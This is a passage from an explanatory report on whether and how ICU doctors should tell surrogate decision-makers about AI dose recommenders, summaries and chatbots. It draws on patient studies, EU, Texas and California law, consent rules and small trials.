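The strongest reason for telling families is that they cannot correct a program they do not know about. If the program puts survival above everything else and the woman would not, her daughter may be the only person who can point this out. Silence also risks later trust, because the daughter assumes that the doctor chose the dose herself and could feel deceived if she learns from the medical records that a program suggested it. The Philadelphia surrogates were already least confident that doctors would tell them about mistakes.

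Patients outside intensive care often say they want to know about AI used in their care. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues held online focus groups with 42 American patients in late 2022 (*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 2025). The patients discussed four hypothetical uses of AI, including a tool that estimated the risk of sepsis after surgery.

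| What the patient considered important | Number out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Hearing from the care team about every use of AI in their care | 28 |
| Taking part in decisions about whether to use AI in their care | 28 |
| Getting information about how the team uses AI | 30 |
| Hearing how the clinician used an AI result to reach a decision | 31 |

Participants also wanted to know who had made a tool, how well it had performed and whether its developers had tested it on people like them. They were volunteers from a research registry, 34 of them had a university degree, and none was answering while a parent was on a ventilator. The percentages could be quite different among surrogates.

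The case against routinely disclosing AI advice is that it could burden families who have little attention to spare. *Families’ Experiences of Surrogate Decision-Making and Challenges of Shared Decision-Making* (Yamamoto, 2025) explains that relatives who make decisions for a patient tend to carry an emotional burden and may struggle to choose what the patient would have wanted. Mentioning AI gives them something else to worry about, often without giving them anything to decide. Doctors do not usually tell families which risk score or guideline they consulted. In some of the experiments with members of the public, mentioning AI lowered ratings of the doctor even when the doctor had checked its output.

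This burden depends on how often the doctor raises the subject. A program that makes a recommendation every four hours produces six a day for each patient, or 60 over a ten-day stay. If the doctor reported each one to the daughter, she would soon stop listening. One short explanation when her mother is admitted, in a conversation and a leaflet, would take little of her attention. After that, the doctor could mention the program when it changed an important plan or when the decision depended on what her mother would accept. Stroud and colleagues' participants also stressed disclosure when AI was critical to a clinician's decision.

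The comparison with risk scores also has limits. Doctors have used many scores and guidelines for years, and independent researchers have tested them, but a sepsis dose recommender has no such record. If a doctor feels unable to tell a family, "We use this program, but no trial has shown that it saves lives," the hospital should ask whether the program is ready for use on patients.

Researchers could test whether disclosure harms trust by randomly assigning families to different explanations and measuring their trust on the scale Lincoln and colleagues used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.91 points, they would need about 245 surrogates in each of two groups, and more if several came from the same family. The Philadelphia unit took two and a half years to recruit 27, so such a trial would need many hospitals.

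### What law and professional guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets strict transparency requirements for high-risk medical AI, as *artificial intelligence in critical care medicine* notes. However, much of this transparency is for the hospital, which the maker must inform of the system's limits. Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only for uses the Act lists. These include triage software in emergency care but not software that advises on drug doses in an ICU.

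Even once the high-risk duties apply to medical devices in August 2028, this part of Article 26 would not require a hospital to tell the daughter about a dose recommender. National law on informed consent might require it, if a court decided that a patient would need to know about the use of AI before agreeing to treatment.

Texas has a more direct rule. Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, requires practitioners to tell their patients if they use AI for diagnostic purposes, which the law defines to include recommendations on a course of treatment based on the medical record. A sedated patient cannot take in such a notice, but a second Texas law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, allows disclosure to the patient's personal representative. Under the second law, disclosure is due by the day treatment begins or, in an emergency,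 as soon as reasonably possible. It is less clear whether that law covers software that only the doctor sees.

A legal notice may do little to build trust. A hospital could comply by including a line in the admission papers that the daughter signs without reading, and she would still know nothing about how the program affected her mother's treatment.

Professional guidance has begun to address technology and families together. In October 2026, the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) published a consensus on human-centred care. Its 46-member panel included representatives of patients and families, unlike the group that developed the IMPACT framework for judging chatbots.

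TRFT Library & Knowledge Service's *Human-Centred Partnership in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by an expert panel. The panel reviewed evidence on 20 questions in six areas, including technology and innovation, and drafted 53 statements. Experts endorsed 43 of them after two rounds of voting, with 201 people in the first and 149 in the second. The main recommendations include flexible visiting, training staff in empathy and integrating digital technologies into care. The panel also calls for "responsible technological innovation", but the abstract does not mention AI or what staff should tell families about it.

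### When nobody can consent in time

The woman's blood pressure collapses at three in the morning, and her daughter does not answer the phone. The doctor gives noradrenaline at once. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows staff to give treatment that they reasonably believe is in the patient's best interests. They should consult relatives if practical, but a relative cannot consent for the patient without formal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney. American law generally presumes that a patient would consent to urgent treatment if there is no time to ask.

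These rules apply to the drug, however the doctor chose the dose. A program's recommendation does not replace consent or make the emergency treatment more lawful. The doctor still needs to believe the dose is right for this patient, and can explain in the morning what happened and whether the program was involved.

Teng and colleagues argue that standard consent often works poorly in intensive care even outside such emergencies, because patients lack capacity, relatives come and go, and treatment cannot wait. They suggest involving patient and family advisers in the governance of AI where feasible. Before introducing a program, a hospital could ask former patients and relatives what they would want to know and what they would refuse. These people cannot consent for the woman with sepsis, but they might raise objections that doctors and developers had overlooked.

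A hospital could let families opt out when the patient is admitted. The software would then hide its advice, and the doctor would choose doses as before. As long as no trial has shown that the program saves lives, nobody can say that opting out makes the patient worse off. If a trial did show a benefit, opting out could reduce the patient's chance of survival. A daughter deciding for her mother would then have to consider whether her mother would have refused the software's advice, and set aside her own dislike of computers.

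Research requires separate consent, because the patient takes part in a study as well as receiving treatment. Kazi and colleagues first asked surrogates for consent, then asked patients who had regained the capacity to decide, all of whom agreed. But their study involved only questionnaires, and people may feel differently on learning that an experimental program influenced their treatment.

Missing consent can also distort a trial. It appears to be why researchers excluded about a fifth of the patients in the automated ventilation trial from the analysis. If excluded patients are more likely to have died or to have distrustful families, the results no longer describe everyone who received the treatment.

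### Summaries and chatbots for families

Some AI tools are for relatives. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago tested daily AI-generated written updates to supplement conversations with staff. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Written Communication for Families of Intensive Care Unit Patients*, the trial's entry on the clinical trials website DecenTrialz, records 27 participants between July and October 2025. The trial was for surrogates with whom staff expected communication to be difficult, for example because the illness was complex or the relatives were anxious or hard to reach. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

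DecenTrialz's *Evaluating the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Family Conversations* describes another planned trial, in which doctors would use GPT-4 to summarise their conversations with families. The researchers wanted to recruit 40 doctors and relatives at two sites. They hoped to save doctors time on notes and give families a clearer account of what was said. Teng and colleagues warn that using AI to listen to conversations extends surveillance beyond the usual medical record. The daughter might mention a family quarrel or her own depression in such a meeting, so she needs to agree to the recording for herself as well as for her mother.

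A fluent summary can also mislead by omission. Teng and colleagues describe an AI-written handover that reads well but misses a rising need for vasopressors. A family update with the same omission might read: "Your mother's blood pressure was stable overnight at 66." The daughter would take this as good news, but if the noradrenaline dose had tripled to keep the pressure there, her mother would be getting worse.

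A doctor or nurse who edits the update could add the dose and explain it, but may miss the omission if the text looks complete. To catch it, they have to compare the summary with the patient's chart, which takes some of the time the software was meant to save. Editing can also change what the law requires. In California, a law in force since 1 January 2025 generally requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them.

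Accurate summaries would not necessarily increase trust either. They mainly explain the patient's condition, which doctors did in nearly every meeting that Lincoln and colleagues recorded. Emotional support and questions about the patient's values were among the behaviours associated with greater trust. A daily summary could help if it left more time in the meeting for these, but it could do harm if staff used it to replace the meeting.

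Chatbots let relatives ask questions when no doctor is free. In a Society of Critical Care Medicine podcast, Brandon Hunter discusses his study of whether a chatbot could feasibly support parents' understanding in a paediatric ICU. Such a tool could explain at midnight what a vasopressor does. This might help parents who do not know what to ask, like those in the neonatal focus groups.

A feasibility study can establish whether parents use a chatbot and whether it works in a busy unit. A larger trial would be needed to show whether parents understand more and make decisions closer to what is best for the child. A chatbot is riskier when families ask whether a patient should have a drug than when they ask what the drug does. Without the latest scan, it might tell a patient's daughter that people with low blood pressure need more fluid, just after the doctor has explained why her mother should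 not have any. The daughter would have two conflicting opinions and no way to judge between them, so the chatbot should refer questions about her mother's own treatment to the team.
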